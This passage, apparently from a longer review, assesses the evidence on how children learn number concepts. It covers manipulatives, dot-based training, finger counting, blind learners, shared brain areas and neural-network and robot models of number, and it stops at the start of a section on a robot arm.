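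| Design | Studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| One group, tested before and after | 12 | 1.22 |
| Two groups, not assigned at random | 30 | 0.28 |
| Two groups, assigned at random | 13 | 0.16 |

Students usually improve after weeks of lessons, whatever the teacher uses, so studies with only one group are a poor guide to what the objects contributed. In the randomised experiments, which are the best guide, the average effect was 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.30). An effect of that size would put the typical student taught with objects above about 56% of those taught without them.

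Three-quarters of the studies also treated students in the same class as if they had learned independently. Classmates share a teacher, so the effect of a good teacher can be mistaken for an effect of the blocks. Studies that accounted for this had an average effect of 0.19, compared with 0.41 for the rest.

The results also varied widely between studies. A standard measure of disagreement between studies was 277.8, compared with about 54 expected from chance alone, so chance doesn't explain roughly four-fifths of the variation. In a 1963 study of 90 first-graders, those who used Cuisenaire rods (coloured rods of different lengths) did better than those who used a textbook, with an effect size of 0.89. In a 2007 study of 16 first-graders, those who learned addition and subtraction with counters did worse than the others, with an effect size of −0.93. Objects helped more with fractions (0.69)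 than with arithmetic (0.27).

The results do not clearly show that young children benefit most. Jean Piaget, Jerome Bruner and Maria Montessori all gave reasons to expect this, because young children depend more on handling things to understand them. On tests of the basic facts that the lessons had covered, the effect was −0.09 for children aged three to six, not reliably different from zero, and 0.81 for those aged seven to 11. When Carbonneau and colleagues averaged all kinds of test, the youngest group showed a benefit of 0.33. Only eight to ten studies covered this group, so both figures for it are uncertain.

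Students of all ages gained little, with an average effect of 0.13, when they had to apply what they had learned to something new, such as going from addition to multiplication. A more recent review by Byrne and colleagues (2023) also found mixed evidence on physical materials, and many of the studies used weak methods.

On this evidence, handling objects probably helps a little on average. But the students who used objects usually learned the symbols too, so the trials do not show that objects alone would have been enough. Classes taught only with symbols often did just as well, so students did not need to handle objects for each new lesson. But those students could have been relying on what they had learned from objects years before.

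### Learning large numerals from their names

To read 232, a child has to know that the first 2 stands for far more than the last. Teachers often explain this with base-10 blocks: small cubes for ones, bars of ten cubes for tens and flat squares of a hundred cubes for hundreds. The blocks for 232 are two squares, three bars and two cubes, which together contain 232 cubes. Although this display grounds the numeral in the full quantity it represents, some children count the pieces and answer "seven".

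Yuan, Prather and colleagues (2021), in *The first step to learning place value*, compared base-10 blocks with simpler materials in three experiments with children mostly aged four to six. An experimenter said a number, such as "thirteen", and built it while the child watched. The child then copied it. In some groups the child only laid out digit cards, and in others the child also built the number from blocks or on an abacus. The training covered only 15 or 20 numbers and included very little explanation.

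Before and after the practice, the children took a test with different numbers. For example, they had to choose which numeral, 350 or 305, was "three hundred and five". In the first two experiments they also had to say which of two numerals showed the larger number.

| What the children copied | Children | Correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | | |
| Digit cards | 27 | 78%, then 81% |
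| Digit cards and an abacus | 23 | no reliable gain |
| Digit cards and base-10 blocks | 25 | no reliable gain |
| *Experiment 2* | | |
| Digit cards | 42 | 75%, then 78% |
| Cards such as 200, 30 and 2, stacked to make 232 | 51 | 76%, then 79% |
| *Experiment 3, with no numerals during practice* | | |
| An ordinary abacus | 19 | no reliable gain |
| An abacus with discs of three sizes | 19 | no reliable gain |
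| Loose discs of three sizes | 21 | 84%, then 89% |

The result with loose discs is the most surprising. Children who heard "two hundred and thirty-two" and laid out two big discs, three medium ones and two small ones later got better at matching names to written numerals, although they had seen no numerals during practice. The size of a big disc shows only that hundreds are bigger than tens, since the disc doesn't contain a hundred of anything.

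Yuan and colleagues conclude that physical models help by analogy, meaning that a child learns by lining up the parts of two patterns, such as the words "two hundred", "thirty" and "two" with the digits 2, 3 and 2, and noticing that they are related in the same way. Loose discs make this easy because they differ only in size. Base-10 blocks make it harder because the child could attend to the pieces, the cubes inside them or the total. The copying errors fit this explanation, since children copied 98% of numbers correctly with digit cards alone but only 79% when they also had to use the blocks. Yuan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which children learned calculation less well with realistic play money than with plain white paper marked with numbers.

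The gains were very small, however. A rise from 78% to 81% on a test of 32 questions is about one more correct answer per child, and the children answered the same questions twice, so some may have improved from repeating the test. In the first and third experiments, Yuan and colleagues tested whether each group improved, but not whether one group improved more than another. With about 20 children in a group, one group's gain can be statistically significant and another's not, even if the two materials are equally good.

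The experiments are stronger evidence that children can learn something from a few pairs of names and numerals than that they cannot learn from blocks. The children also learned only a limited amount. They could match names to numerals and judge roughly which was larger, but the test did not require them to know that a hundred is ten tens. Before the experiment, they already had some idea that "hundred" means a lot, perhaps from hearing people talk about hundreds of things, from seeing large collections, or both.

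### Dots against numerals

If children understand numerals by turning them into rough amounts, practice at judging amounts should improve their arithmetic. Honoré and Noël (2016) tested this in *Improving Preschoolers' Arithmetic through Number Magnitude Training* with 56 Belgian children, whose average age was five years and nine months. They randomly divided the children into three groups. Over ten half-hour sessions, one group played games with dots, another played the same games with numerals, and the third listened to stories and answered questions about them.

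In one game, children gave the bag with the fewest sweets to the smallest bear and the bag with the most to the biggest. The bags showed either dots or numerals. In the other game, children placed a set of dots or a numeral on a line. Neither game involved adding. Before and after the sessions, the children solved 12 addition problems. In each, they saw some Easter eggs and a numeral showing how many more eggs there were, then chose between the correct total and a total that was off by one.

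| Training | Addition score before | Addition score after |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 62% | 76% |
| Dots | 54% | 61% |
| Stories | 65% | 65% |

The improvement with numerals was about 0.9 standard deviations of the children's initial scores, while the improvement with dots was about 0.5 and was not statistically significant. Honoré and Noël conclude that arithmetic depends on a separate, exact understanding of number symbols rather than on the approximate number system.

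That conclusion goes further than the results support. The test had 12 questions with two possible answers each, so a child could easily gain or lose two correct answers by luck. Its reliability was only 0.41 before training and 0.55 after, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The problems also required children to read a numeral, which the numeral group had been practising. The improvement differed reliably across the three groups, but the follow-up statistical tests checked each group's progress separately and did not compare numerals directly with dots.

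It is also unclear how much the dot games sharpened the children's sense of quantity. Before training, the dot group got only 48% of the easiest comparisons right, such as seven puzzle pieces against 14, although infants can distinguish sets in this ratio. Many of the children probably did not understand the task or were not paying attention. When the group's score rose to 87%, the children may have learned how to do the task rather than how to see number more precisely.

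### Number games in Delhi

Dillon and colleagues ran a much larger trial with 1,540 children in 214 preschools in poor areas of Delhi. The children were 4.9 years old on average. They randomly assigned each preschool to mathematical games, to social games with similar rules but no mathematics, or to its usual lessons. The children in both game groups played for three hours a week for four months.

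Two of the five mathematical games involved adding or comparing large sets of dots. In a third, children moved a token along a board one space for each figure on a card. The other two were about shapes and maps. Afterwards the researchers used dots and shapes to test the children's intuitive abilities. They also tested the children's knowledge of number words, numerals, simple sums and geometric terms.

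| Effect of the mathematical games, compared with usual lessons | 0–3 months later | 6–9 months later | 12–15 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive tests | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Tests with words and symbols | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The intuitive gains were still there a year later, even though the children no longer had the games. The gains with words and symbols were small at first and then disappeared. Even in the first few months, they did not extend to simple spoken sums. A substantial later benefit to school mathematics is unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from about −0.05 to 0.14.

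Among children who had only their usual lessons, those who did better on the intuitive tests also did better with words and symbols, as in earlier studies. The trial shows that such a correlation can mislead researchers into expecting the games to work.

But it is a weaker test of the sense of number than it appears, because most of the 0.42 gain came from the shape test. In the first round of tests, children who had played the mathematical games picked out the odd shape 36% of the time, compared with 25% for children who had the usual lessons. When they compared sets of dots, the two groups scored 63% and 61%. Even if a sharper sense of number helps children with sums, an improvement of two percentage points might be too small to have a measurable effect.

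The games also replaced part of a curriculum that included number words and numerals. Children who played them did no worse with symbols later, despite spending less time on those lessons. Dillon and colleagues suggest that the games might work better if they alternated between pictures and symbols or if children played them while learning arithmetic at school.

### An adult result that did not last

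For several years, the strongest evidence that training with dots improves arithmetic came from adults. In 2013, Joonkoo Park and Elizabeth Brannon had adults watch sets of 9 to 36 dots move behind a screen or out from behind it, and estimate the sum or difference. After six or ten 25-minute sessions, they improved more at adding and subtracting two- and three-digit numbers than adults who had put numerals in order, practised general knowledge or had no training. Park and Brannon found a similar result in 2014, as did an independent group in 2018.

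People who practised adding dots got better at sums but not at comparing sets of dots, so a sharper approximate number system could not explain their progress. Lindskog and Winman (2016), in *No evidence of learning in non-symbolic numerical tasks*, disputed that the participants had learned anything from the dot tasks.

Szkudlarek, Park and Brannon (2021), in *Failure to replicate the benefit of approximate arithmetic training*, then ran four more experiments with 318 adults. Those who added and subtracted dots improved no more at sums than those who put numerals in order, compared two sets of dots, or judged whether a set was larger than one set and smaller than another. The first experiment had only two training sessions, but the others had six. The researchers published their plan for the fourth in advance and tested enough people to have a 99% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.68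 standard deviations, the smallest in the original research. Two of them had made the original discovery, so the new experiments are unlikely to have failed because somebody misunderstood the method.

Hyde, Khanum and Spelke (2014) found that first-graders did written sums faster just after a session of adding or comparing dots than after judging brightness or adding the lengths of lines. *Effects of Non-Symbolic Approximate Number Practice on Symbolic Numerical Abilities* reports the same advantage among children in Pakistan. But those children were no more accurate, and the researchers had not tested their arithmetic beforehand. A single session might also only prompt children to think about numbers.

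In *Cognitive and Neural Effects of a Brief Nonsymbolic Approximate Arithmetic Training*, first-graders who added dots over seven sessions made more progress in arithmetic than children who had no training, but not reliably more than children who did a task with colours. The gain may have come from the extra attention or practice at concentrating.

*A multilevel meta-analysis on the causal effect of approximate number system training (2021)* combined 11 studies with 754 participants. On average, training raised symbolic mathematics scores by 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.22. Correcting for selective publication changed the estimate to −0.04, with an interval too wide to be very informative (−0.58 to 0.50). The uncorrected figures are consistent with a small benefit, but they make it unlikely that weak arithmetic results mainly from an imprecise sense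 of quantity that practice with dots could fix.

### Measuring cups and meaningless shapes

Concrete examples can make it harder to apply mathematics in new situations. Jennifer Kaminski, Vladimir Sloutsky and Andrew Heckler reported in *Science* in 2008 that university students could apply a new piece of mathematics more widely if they had learned it from meaningless shapes rather than concrete examples. The students learned a system with three elements that works like a clock with three hours. One and one make two, one and two bring you back to the start, and two and two make one.

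Some students learned these rules as ways of combining arbitrary shapes. Others learned them from measuring cups, where pouring together two-thirds of a cup and another two-thirds fills one cup and leaves one-third over. Some of this second group also saw examples with slices of pizza or tennis balls. Both groups learned the rules, but the students who had learned with shapes then did much better at an unfamiliar children's game that followed the same rules.

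Dirk De Bock and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in 2011 and confirmed this result, but the students' explanations led them to doubt how well those who had learned with shapes understood the underlying mathematics. They also added a test with a new concrete example, and students who had learned from a concrete example could apply their knowledge to it. The original result may therefore partly reflect how closely the lesson resembled the test, since the game, like the lesson with shapes, required students to apply rules to arbitrary objects.

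*Towards a taxonomy of concreteness and abstraction in mathematics education (2025)* points out that "concrete" can mean familiar, tangible or specific. The measuring cups were familiar, but the students only saw them on a screen and didn't pour anything. The students also already knew ordinary arithmetic, so the experiment is evidence about how adults extend a rule and has little bearing on whether children need objects to understand addition.

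*Concreteness fading in mathematics and science instruction* (Fyfe, McNeil and colleagues, 2014) recommends a compromise in which teachers begin with concrete materials and gradually replace them with symbols. *Making Concreteness Fading More Concrete* traces the idea to Bruner, who proposed in 1966 that people learn through action, then images, then symbols. A child might push three blocks and two blocks together, later work with a drawing of them, and finally write 3 + 2. At each step, the teacher should point out that the new form stands for the same thing as the old one.

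Emily Fyfe, Nicole McNeil and Stephanie Borjas tested this method with children in a 2015 study. Learning and the Brain's *Concrete + Abstract = Math Learning* reports that children who had only abstract materials did worse on the early practice problems, while those who had only concrete materials scored lowest when applying what they had learned to new problems. Children who moved from concrete to abstract materials did well on both.

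*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Concrete-Representational-Abstract Math Approach* also found, across 30 single-case studies, that moving through these stages helped pupils. In these studies, researchers follow a few pupils and compare each one's work before and during the lessons. This comparison can show that a pupil made progress, but not that the same amount of teaching with symbols alone would have produced less progress.

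### Adults learning invented numerals

Researchers can control how adults learn number symbols much more tightly if the symbols are new. They invent a set of shapes, decide which number each one stands for, and choose what evidence the learner gets. One group learns the shapes in a grounded way, by seeing each one with sets of dots. Another group learns only the order of the shapes, as if memorising an unfamiliar alphabet.

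*Learning artificial number symbols with ordinal and magnitude information* (Weiers, Inglis and Gilmore, 2023) describes two experiments in which adults learned shapes as number symbols, either from the amounts they stood for or from their order. Those who learned from amounts could put the shapes in order, and those who learned the order could judge what amounts the shapes stood for. Both groups could also match shapes to sets of dots fairly accurately.

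Success with dots shows that perception can give a new symbol a numerical meaning, even though each look at a set yields only an estimate. Suppose a shape always appears with 20 dots and the learner has a *w* of 0.12, the average that Pica's team found for French adults. One estimate has an error of 0.12 × 20, or 2.4 dots. If the errors are independent and the learner remembers the average of *k* estimates, the error of that average is

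$$\frac{w \times n}{\sqrt{k}}$$

After 25 sets, the error falls to about 0.5 dots, so an imprecise sense of quantity can in principle give a symbol a fairly precise meaning. But the learner still sees each new set with an error of 2.4 dots. Without counting, the learner could not reliably tell whether a set had 20 dots or 21, and so whether the shape was the right label for it.

Learning from dots also does not guarantee that people grasp the order of the symbols. Ian Lyons and Sian Beilock found in 2009 that adults with good working memory (the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds) worked out the order of shapes they had learned from dots, while adults with weaker working memory learned less about it. Lyons and Daniel Ansari taught adults in a similar way that year and also found that people differed in how well they understood the shapes as one ordered set. Rebecca Merkley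 and Gaia Scerif reported in 2015 that visual features of the dots other than their number influenced what people learned about the symbols, so learners may attach a symbol partly to area or size. Tests of the approximate number system have a similar problem.

The two ways of learning may also affect brain activity differently. In *Is Order the Defining Feature of Magnitude Representation?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2012) taught 54 college students the same meaningless symbols, one group from patterns of dots and the other from horizontal positions on a screen. They then recorded electrical activity from the students' scalps and looked for a distance effect, a difference between the responses to symbols that are close together and symbols that are far apart. The effect came later and was reversed in the students who had learned positions. But people also see positions on a screen, so this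 experiment compares two kinds of perceptual learning rather than grounded learning with learning from symbols alone.

It is surprising that adults can work out amounts from order, because order alone doesn't determine them. If a learner knows only the order of three shapes, the shapes could stand for 1, 2 and 3, for 10, 20 and 30, or for 5, 6 and 100. Adults have to fill in the rest, and the obvious way is to assume equal steps, as in the number sequence they already know. Knowing a few of the amounts makes this much easier. If the third shape stands for 30 dots and the seventh for 70, equal steps make the fifth 50. Weiers and colleagues found that people did better when they learned the order of all the shapes and the amounts for just a few of them.

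Subset-knowers are in nearly the same position as those adults, since they know the order of the number words and the exact meanings of the first few, but these children take years to work out what the other words mean. The adults already understand how a list of symbols can stand for increasing amounts, so they only have to find out where the new shapes belong in such a list.

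## Evidence from fingers, blindness and the brain

If bodily experience is part of the concept of number, people with unusual bodies or senses should think about number differently. Trials with blocks and dots cannot test this, because all the children in them could see and handle objects. Better evidence comes from children who do or don't count on their fingers, people blind from birth, and brain areas that people use for both numbers and hands.

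### Two versions of the embodied view

George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez set out a strong version of the embodied view in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). They start from an inborn ability to recognise and combine up to three or four objects, citing infant experiments such as Wynn's as evidence. They argue that people build the rest of arithmetic through conceptual metaphor, which means using the logic of something they know from bodily experience to understand another subject.

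In one of Lakoff and Núñez's metaphors, arithmetic is collecting objects. A number is the size of a collection, and adding means putting two collections together. Facts about objects become laws of arithmetic. Three stones and two stones make the same pile whichever go down first, so 3 + 2 = 2 + 3. This metaphor doesn't naturally extend to negative numbers, because a collection can't contain minus two stones. In another metaphor, arithmetic is moving along a path. Zero is the starting point, adding two means taking two steps forward, and the negative numbers are the places behind the start. Lakoff and Núñez hold that the concept of addition consists of these metaphors, rather than the metaphors being only a way to teach it.

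The weak version of the embodied view is that bodily experience helps children learn arithmetic but is not part of what they end up knowing.

If the strong version is right, adults should still use their perceptual and motor systems to calculate, and people with very different bodily experience should have different or poorer number concepts. If the weak version is right, children should be able to use any aid that shows quantities clearly, stop using it later, and replace one kind of experience with another. Normal number concepts in people who are blind or don't count on their fingers would be weak evidence against the strong version, because these people can still collect objects and walk along a path.

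### Counting on fingers

Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026), in *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, followed 207 Swiss children from the age of four and a half to seven and a half and watched them add twice a year. The children used three main finger methods, which for 3 + 2 work like this:

- raise three fingers on one hand and two on the other, then count them all
- count out both numbers in one run, "one, two, three, four, five"
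- start from "three" and raise two fingers while saying "four, five"

The fingers stand for the things being added in the first method, but only keep track of how many words the child has counted in the last. Of the 57 children who used all three methods, 40 started using them in roughly this order, sometimes starting two at once. By the end of the study, even children who still used their fingers did 80% of the sums in their heads, and got 96% of those right. This fits the weak version's prediction that children can outgrow using their fingers, although Krenger and colleagues point out that the order does not prove that one method leads to the next.

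Young children who use their fingers are better at adding. In *Do children need counting principle knowledge to count on their fingers?*, Krenger and Thevenot (2025) found that four- and five-year-olds who used their fingers solved 42% of simple additions, compared with 15% for other children. By about age eight the relationship reverses, because many of the best former finger users have stopped. An article from the University of Wollongong reports that only 12 children in the Swiss research never used their fingers, and these children performed worst. But finger users also scored higher on a reasoning test (8.1 points versus 5.3), so they may have discovered finger counting because they were already quicker learners.

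Training studies can separate these explanations. In *Finger counting training enhances addition performance in kindergarteners* (2024), Poletti, Krenger and colleagues taught five- and six-year-olds the first finger method in six ten-minute lessons. They randomly assigned whole classes to finger training or a comparison group. The table shows the results for children who had not used their fingers beforehand.

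| Comparison group | Finger training, before and after | Comparison group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| No training (131 children) | 37%, then 77% | 40%, then 48% |
| No training (21 children) | 28%, then 90% | 26%, then 40% |
| Learned the same sums by heart (31 children) | 22%, then 91% | 16%, then 39% |

After training, the groups differed by 0.89 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.36 in the third, which are very large effects for an hour of teaching. In the first experiment, the trained children still did about as well six weeks later.

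The studies have weaknesses. Only 28 of the 73 classes that signed up for the first experiment finished it, and the teachers who gave the lessons also tested the children. The analysis also treated classmates as independent. A standard correction for this divides the test statistic by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of children per class and *ρ* is the correlation between classmates' scores. With about 4.7 non-finger users per class and a fairly high correlation of 0.2, the correction is about 1.7. This lowers the statistic for the first experiment from 23.4 to about 13, still well above the 4.2 or so needed for significance with 28 classes. The gain is therefore probably real.

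However, the improvement seems to come from being able to count on fingers during the test. In the first experiment, children who started finger counting went from 33% to 87%, while those who did not stayed at about 50%. The test also reversed the practised sums, with 3 + 4 instead of 4 + 3, for example. Children could work these out on their fingers, but those who had memorised "four plus three equals seven" also had to realise that the order makes no difference. Poletti and colleagues accept that they taught a procedure and may not have improved the children's understanding of number.

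Schild, Bauch and Nuerk (2020), in *A Finger-Based Numerical Training Failed to Improve Arithmetic Skills in Kindergarten Children*, tried to strengthen the link between fingers and numbers without teaching addition or subtraction. In 50 short sessions, children practised telling their fingers apart, counting on them and showing amounts with them. If children build number concepts from their fingers, this training should have improved their arithmetic. But the 35 children who received it improved no more than 67 children who practised the sounds of language. With groups of this size, the estimated effect is uncertain by about 0.4 standard deviations either way, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but a benefit as large as the one Poletti found is unlikely.

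Results from broader programmes are mixed. In *Design and evaluation of a systematic finger-based intervention for early numeracy*, Roesch, Conze and Moeller (2026) found that 12 sessions with fingers slightly improved five- and six-year-olds' overall number skills compared with children who had no extra lessons (49.6 versus 46.9 points out of 74), but the improvement in arithmetic alone was not significant. The best sign that fingers themselves help comes from a trial by Orrantia and colleagues, which they also describe. In that trial, three-year-olds learned more about what number words mean when their lessons included finger gestures than when similar lessons did not.

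Objects seem to work as well as fingers for addition. Lê, Noël and Thevenot (2024), in *The efficacy of manipulatives versus fingers in supporting young children’s addition skills*, gave 93 Vietnamese four- and five-year-olds tokens and plastic apples and let them choose how to add. The children were right 70% of the time with fingers and 81% with objects. Because they chose their own method, the difference does not show that objects are better, but it does not support the idea that fingers are special because children feel the quantity in their own hands.

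Some children do well without using their fingers. *The role of fingers in number processing in young children* (Lafay, Thevenot and colleagues, 2013) found children who never counted on their fingers but reached the highest possible level on the give-N task. Krenger and Thevenot cite research showing intact arithmetic in children with hemiplegia, a weakness or paralysis of one side of the body. Fingers are useful because they are always available and a child can see several at once, but children can learn arithmetic without them.

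### Open hands and the left-to-right line

Links between number and the body might exist before children learn to count. In *The link between number and action in human infants*, Decarli, Veggiotti and de Hevia (2022) showed 40 infants aged seven to nine months pictures of dots paired with pictures of hands. For half the infants, the hands were more open when there were more dots (4, 16 or 64), and for the other half they were more closed. Once the infants had lost interest, they saw new pairs with 8 or 32 dots.

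Infants who had learned that more dots go with a more open hand looked for an average of 11.7 seconds at pairs that broke this rule and 5.9 seconds at pairs that followed it. Infants who had seen the reverse rule looked at both kinds for about the same time, which suggests they had not learned it. The dots became smaller as their number rose, so the infants were not simply matching a wide grip to a big dot.

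Decarli, Rämä and colleagues (2022), in *Electrophysiological Evidence for A Number–Action Mapping in Infancy*, looked for the same link in the brain activity of 19 infants aged three to four months. Matching and mismatching pairs produced different activity, but the difference depended on where on the scalp the researchers measured it. They found no reliable difference when they averaged over all the positions they analysed.

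These results only weakly support the strong embodied view. The infants only looked at still pictures of hands, so they neither saw nor performed any action. Infants of this age also pair larger numbers with longer lines, which suggests a general tendency to match more of one thing with more of another. If infants already make the match at three months, when they are only beginning to reach for things, they can hardly have learned it through long practice at grasping.

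Adults associate numbers with positions in space. Stanislas Dehaene, Serge Bossini and Pascal Giraux reported in 1993 that people who press keys to say whether a number is odd or even respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large ones with the right. Psychologists call this the SNARC effect, short for "spatial-numerical association of response codes". It looks like evidence for the path metaphor, because people were not asked about size or position.

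A 2008 meta-analysis of 46 studies by Guilherme Wood and colleagues found this basic effect reliable. Lincoln Colling and colleagues failed to reproduce a related effect, in which merely seeing a small number shifts attention to the left. Their 2020 study tested 1,105 people in 17 laboratories and found an effect close to zero.

The reliable effect depends on people's reading habits and on the task. Samuel Shaki, Martin Fischer and William Petrusic found in 2009 that Canadians, who read from left to right, showed the usual effect, while Palestinians, who read both words and numbers from right to left, showed the reverse. Israelis, who read Hebrew from right to left but numbers from left to right, showed no reliable effect. In the 1993 experiments, people responded to 5 as a large number when the numbers ranged from 0 to 5, and as a small one when they ranged from 4 to 9. Later studies found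 similar effects with letters and months.

People seem to lay out any familiar sequence in space, in a direction they learn from their culture. They do this with the months, but the concept of March does not consist of a place on the left. A habit that varies this much between people who all understand 5 is unlikely to be part of the concept of 5. Núñez's later finding that the Yupno have exact numbers but do not spread them along a line supports this conclusion.

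### Arithmetic without sight

If number concepts depended on seeing sets of objects or watching people count on their fingers, people blind from birth should have trouble with arithmetic. Virginie Crollen and colleagues tested this in a 2011 study, which Schild and colleagues describe. Blind children aged seven to 13 used their fingers less than sighted children and matched fingers to numbers less consistently, but they were just as good at working out how many items there were.

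The blind children could tell their fingers apart as well as the sighted children, so poor finger sense does not explain why they used their fingers less. They also had better working memory, which may have let them keep track of a count without them. The weak embodied view predicts this kind of substitution. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review of how the senses affect early development, reports that blind children match or outperform sighted children at counting, mental arithmetic and finding the midpoint between two numbers.

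Blind people also use the same main brain area for arithmetic as sighted people. In 2016, Shipra Kanjlia and colleagues scanned 17 people blind from birth and 19 blindfolded sighted people as they solved spoken equations and did a language task. In both groups, the equations produced more activity than the language task in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of the brain that is active in many number tasks. Activity there was greater for hard equations such as 27 − 12 = *x* than for easy ones such as 7 − 2 = *x*. This area can therefore develop without input from the eyes, although the blind participants also used parts of the brain that process vision in sighted people.

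Vision appears to influence how people arrange numbers in space. Salillas, Graná and colleagues (2009), in *Numbers in the Blind's “Eye”*, say that blind people show the SNARC effect, but found that numbers produced different electrical signals in blind and sighted people's brains. In 2013, Crollen and colleagues had people respond with their hands crossed. Sighted people still linked small numbers with the left side of space, but people blind from birth linked them with the left hand, even though it was on the right. *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* also reports a difference in visually impaired children. Since blind people calculate well, these differences suggest that how a person pictures numbers can change without harming arithmetic.

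This evidence shows that exact arithmetic does not require vision. The strong embodied view could still be true, because blind people can draw on both of Lakoff and Núñez's metaphors through touch, hearing and movement. A blind child can feel how many spoons are in a drawer, hear a clock strike four and count stairs while climbing them.

### Shared brain areas

The same parts of the brain are often active when people use numbers and when they use their hands. Michael Andres and colleagues found that mental arithmetic and telling one's fingers apart activated overlapping parts of the parietal lobes, including the intraparietal sulcus. A meta-analysis cited by Decarli and colleagues found four areas shared by number symbols and hand actions, two in the parietal lobes and two in the frontal lobes. Supporters of the embodied view see this overlap as a sign that people think about number partly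 with the systems that control their hands.

But overlap is poor evidence for this. The smallest unit in a typical brain scan is a cube a few millimetres wide, which contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells. Two tasks can activate the same cube by using different cells within it. Even if they use the same cells, those cells might be doing something that both tasks need, such as directing attention or keeping things in order. The intraparietal sulcus is also active in tasks that involve space, grasping and combining information from different senses. We could equally conclude from the overlap that people think about their fingers with their number system.

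*Finger-Based Numerical Training Increases Sensorimotor Activation for Arithmetic in Children* (2022) reports that finger training over a school year increased activity in schoolchildren's brain areas for touch and movement during sums. Classes got the training if their teachers were willing, so the trained and untrained groups may have differed in other ways. If the result is right, this activity may reflect how a person learned to add rather than something essential to addition.

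Brain damage is a better test of whether an area is necessary. In Gerstmann syndrome, patients have trouble with calculation, writing, telling left from right and recognising their own fingers. This may be because fingers and numbers depend on one system, or because the damage harms several separate systems that lie close together. Elena Rusconi and colleagues proposed in 2009 that it cuts nerve fibres belonging to separate networks where they pass near each other. Good cases are also scarce. A systematic search in *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025) found 27 single-case studies of number skills after damage to the left parietal lobe.

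Animal experiments allow more control because researchers can briefly switch off a small area of the brain. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (2017) reports that using a drug to switch off this area in monkeys did not show it to be specially necessary for telling visual quantities apart. The study concerns rough quantity, not human arithmetic, but it is a reason not to treat activity in the intraparietal sulcus as proof that number depends on it.

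### The version that survives

The weak version fits the evidence well. Finger counting helps many children solve sums they could not otherwise solve, most children later stop needing it, and children who cannot see or use their hands normally can learn by other means. However, the help does not seem to come mainly from the body. Fingers, like plastic apples, help because the child can set out one for each thing and count them.

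The strong version has much less support, and it also has a logical problem. To learn addition from piles of stones, a child must know which facts about piles carry over to arithmetic. Three stones and two stones make five stones, but three drops of water and two drops can make one drop. The child must already have some idea of number to treat the stones as a good model of addition and the drops as a bad one.

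Lakoff and Núñez can reply that children know which facts matter because they are born able to do arithmetic with very small sets. But babies' ability to keep track of individual objects can mostly explain the infant experiments they rely on. The studies of fingers, blindness and the brain don't refute a more modest form of the strong view, that a person needs some experience of separate things through at least one sense, because everyone in these studies had that experience.

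## Neural networks and robots that learn number from images and movement

Researchers cannot control everything a child experiences, but they can choose exactly what a neural network is trained on. They can train one on pictures with no number words, add recordings of a robot's movements, and then scramble the movements to see what difference they made. If the network learns to tell numbers apart, that shows this kind of experience can be enough, though it does not prove that children learn the same way.

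### Units that respond to number

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it gets from the layer before and passes on a single number, its activity. In 2012 Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained a network to reproduce simple pictures. The 51,200 pictures contained up to 32 objects each, according to *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*. Zorzi and Testolin (2018) explain in *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* that the network had no task involving number and got no labels or feedback. Even so, the activity of some units changed steadily with the number of objects, while the activity of others varied with the objects' size.

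Khaled Nasr and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs also had units tuned to number. In 2021 Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported such units in a network with no training. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes how they made this network by randomly rearranging the values in each layer's filters in AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They then gave it pictures of one to 30 dots.

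"Untrained" is not quite accurate, because the rearranged values came from a trained network and kept its overall mix of large and small values. But Nasr and Nieder (2021), in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, also found number units in their network before they trained it. These units responded less consistently than those they found after training. More of them also preferred the smallest or largest numbers, whereas real neurons cover the middle of the range more evenly.

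These results make it more plausible that infants have a rough, untaught sense of number. It might come from looking at things, or simply from having a visual system with many layers, but the networks cannot show which, if either, is true of infants. As Kondapaneni and Perona (2024) point out in *A number sense as an emergent property of the manipulating brain*, researchers also had to pick out the number units and then train a further program, using correct answers, to compare two sets. Infants get no such training. A unit that responds most to seven objects but also to six and eight gives only an estimate, so it does not explain exact arithmetic.

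### A child-like robot's fingers

Robots allow a more direct test of the embodied view, because researchers can give a network information from a body and then take it away. Di Nuovo and McClelland (2019), in *Developing the Knowledge of Number Digits in a child-like Robot*, used the iCub, a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands. The robot made a hand sign for each number from one to nine, and sensors in its joints recorded each sign as 16 values.

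Di Nuovo and McClelland then trained a network to recognise spoken number words from recordings of thousands of people. The network first learned to produce the finger code for each word, then to sort the words into nine categories while still producing the codes. It never received any objects to count, so the experiment tests recognition of the word "four" rather than understanding of how many four is.

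For comparison, other networks learned different codes. One code represented each number as a row of nine digits with that many ones followed by zeros, so four was 111100000. Another gave each word a fixed list of 16 random numbers. The table shows how many new recordings the networks recognised, averaged over 32 runs.

| Code | 2,193 recordings, after one pass | 2,193 recordings, at the end | 8,773 recordings, at the end |
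|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's fingers | 54.0% | 86.7% | 93.6% |
| Row of ones | 53.9% | 86.4% | 93.5% |
| Random numbers | 40.1% | 85.1% | 93.0% |
| No code during main training | 39.5% | 85.4% | 92.8% |

The finger codes helped the network a lot early in training, but most of the advantage had gone by the end. The row of ones worked just as well, so the benefit probably came from any code in which larger numbers have more of something, not from fingers in particular. Random codes helped little in this experiment. In a second experiment with 1,024 recordings, however, networks with random codes eventually did as well as those with finger codes (84.9% and 84.7%), and both did slightly better than a plain network (83.4%).

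Di Nuovo and McClelland compare the fading advantage to how children stop counting on their fingers. This resemblance is weak evidence that the robot learns as children do, because many kinds of extra help matter less once a network has plenty of examples.

### A robot arm that visits each ball

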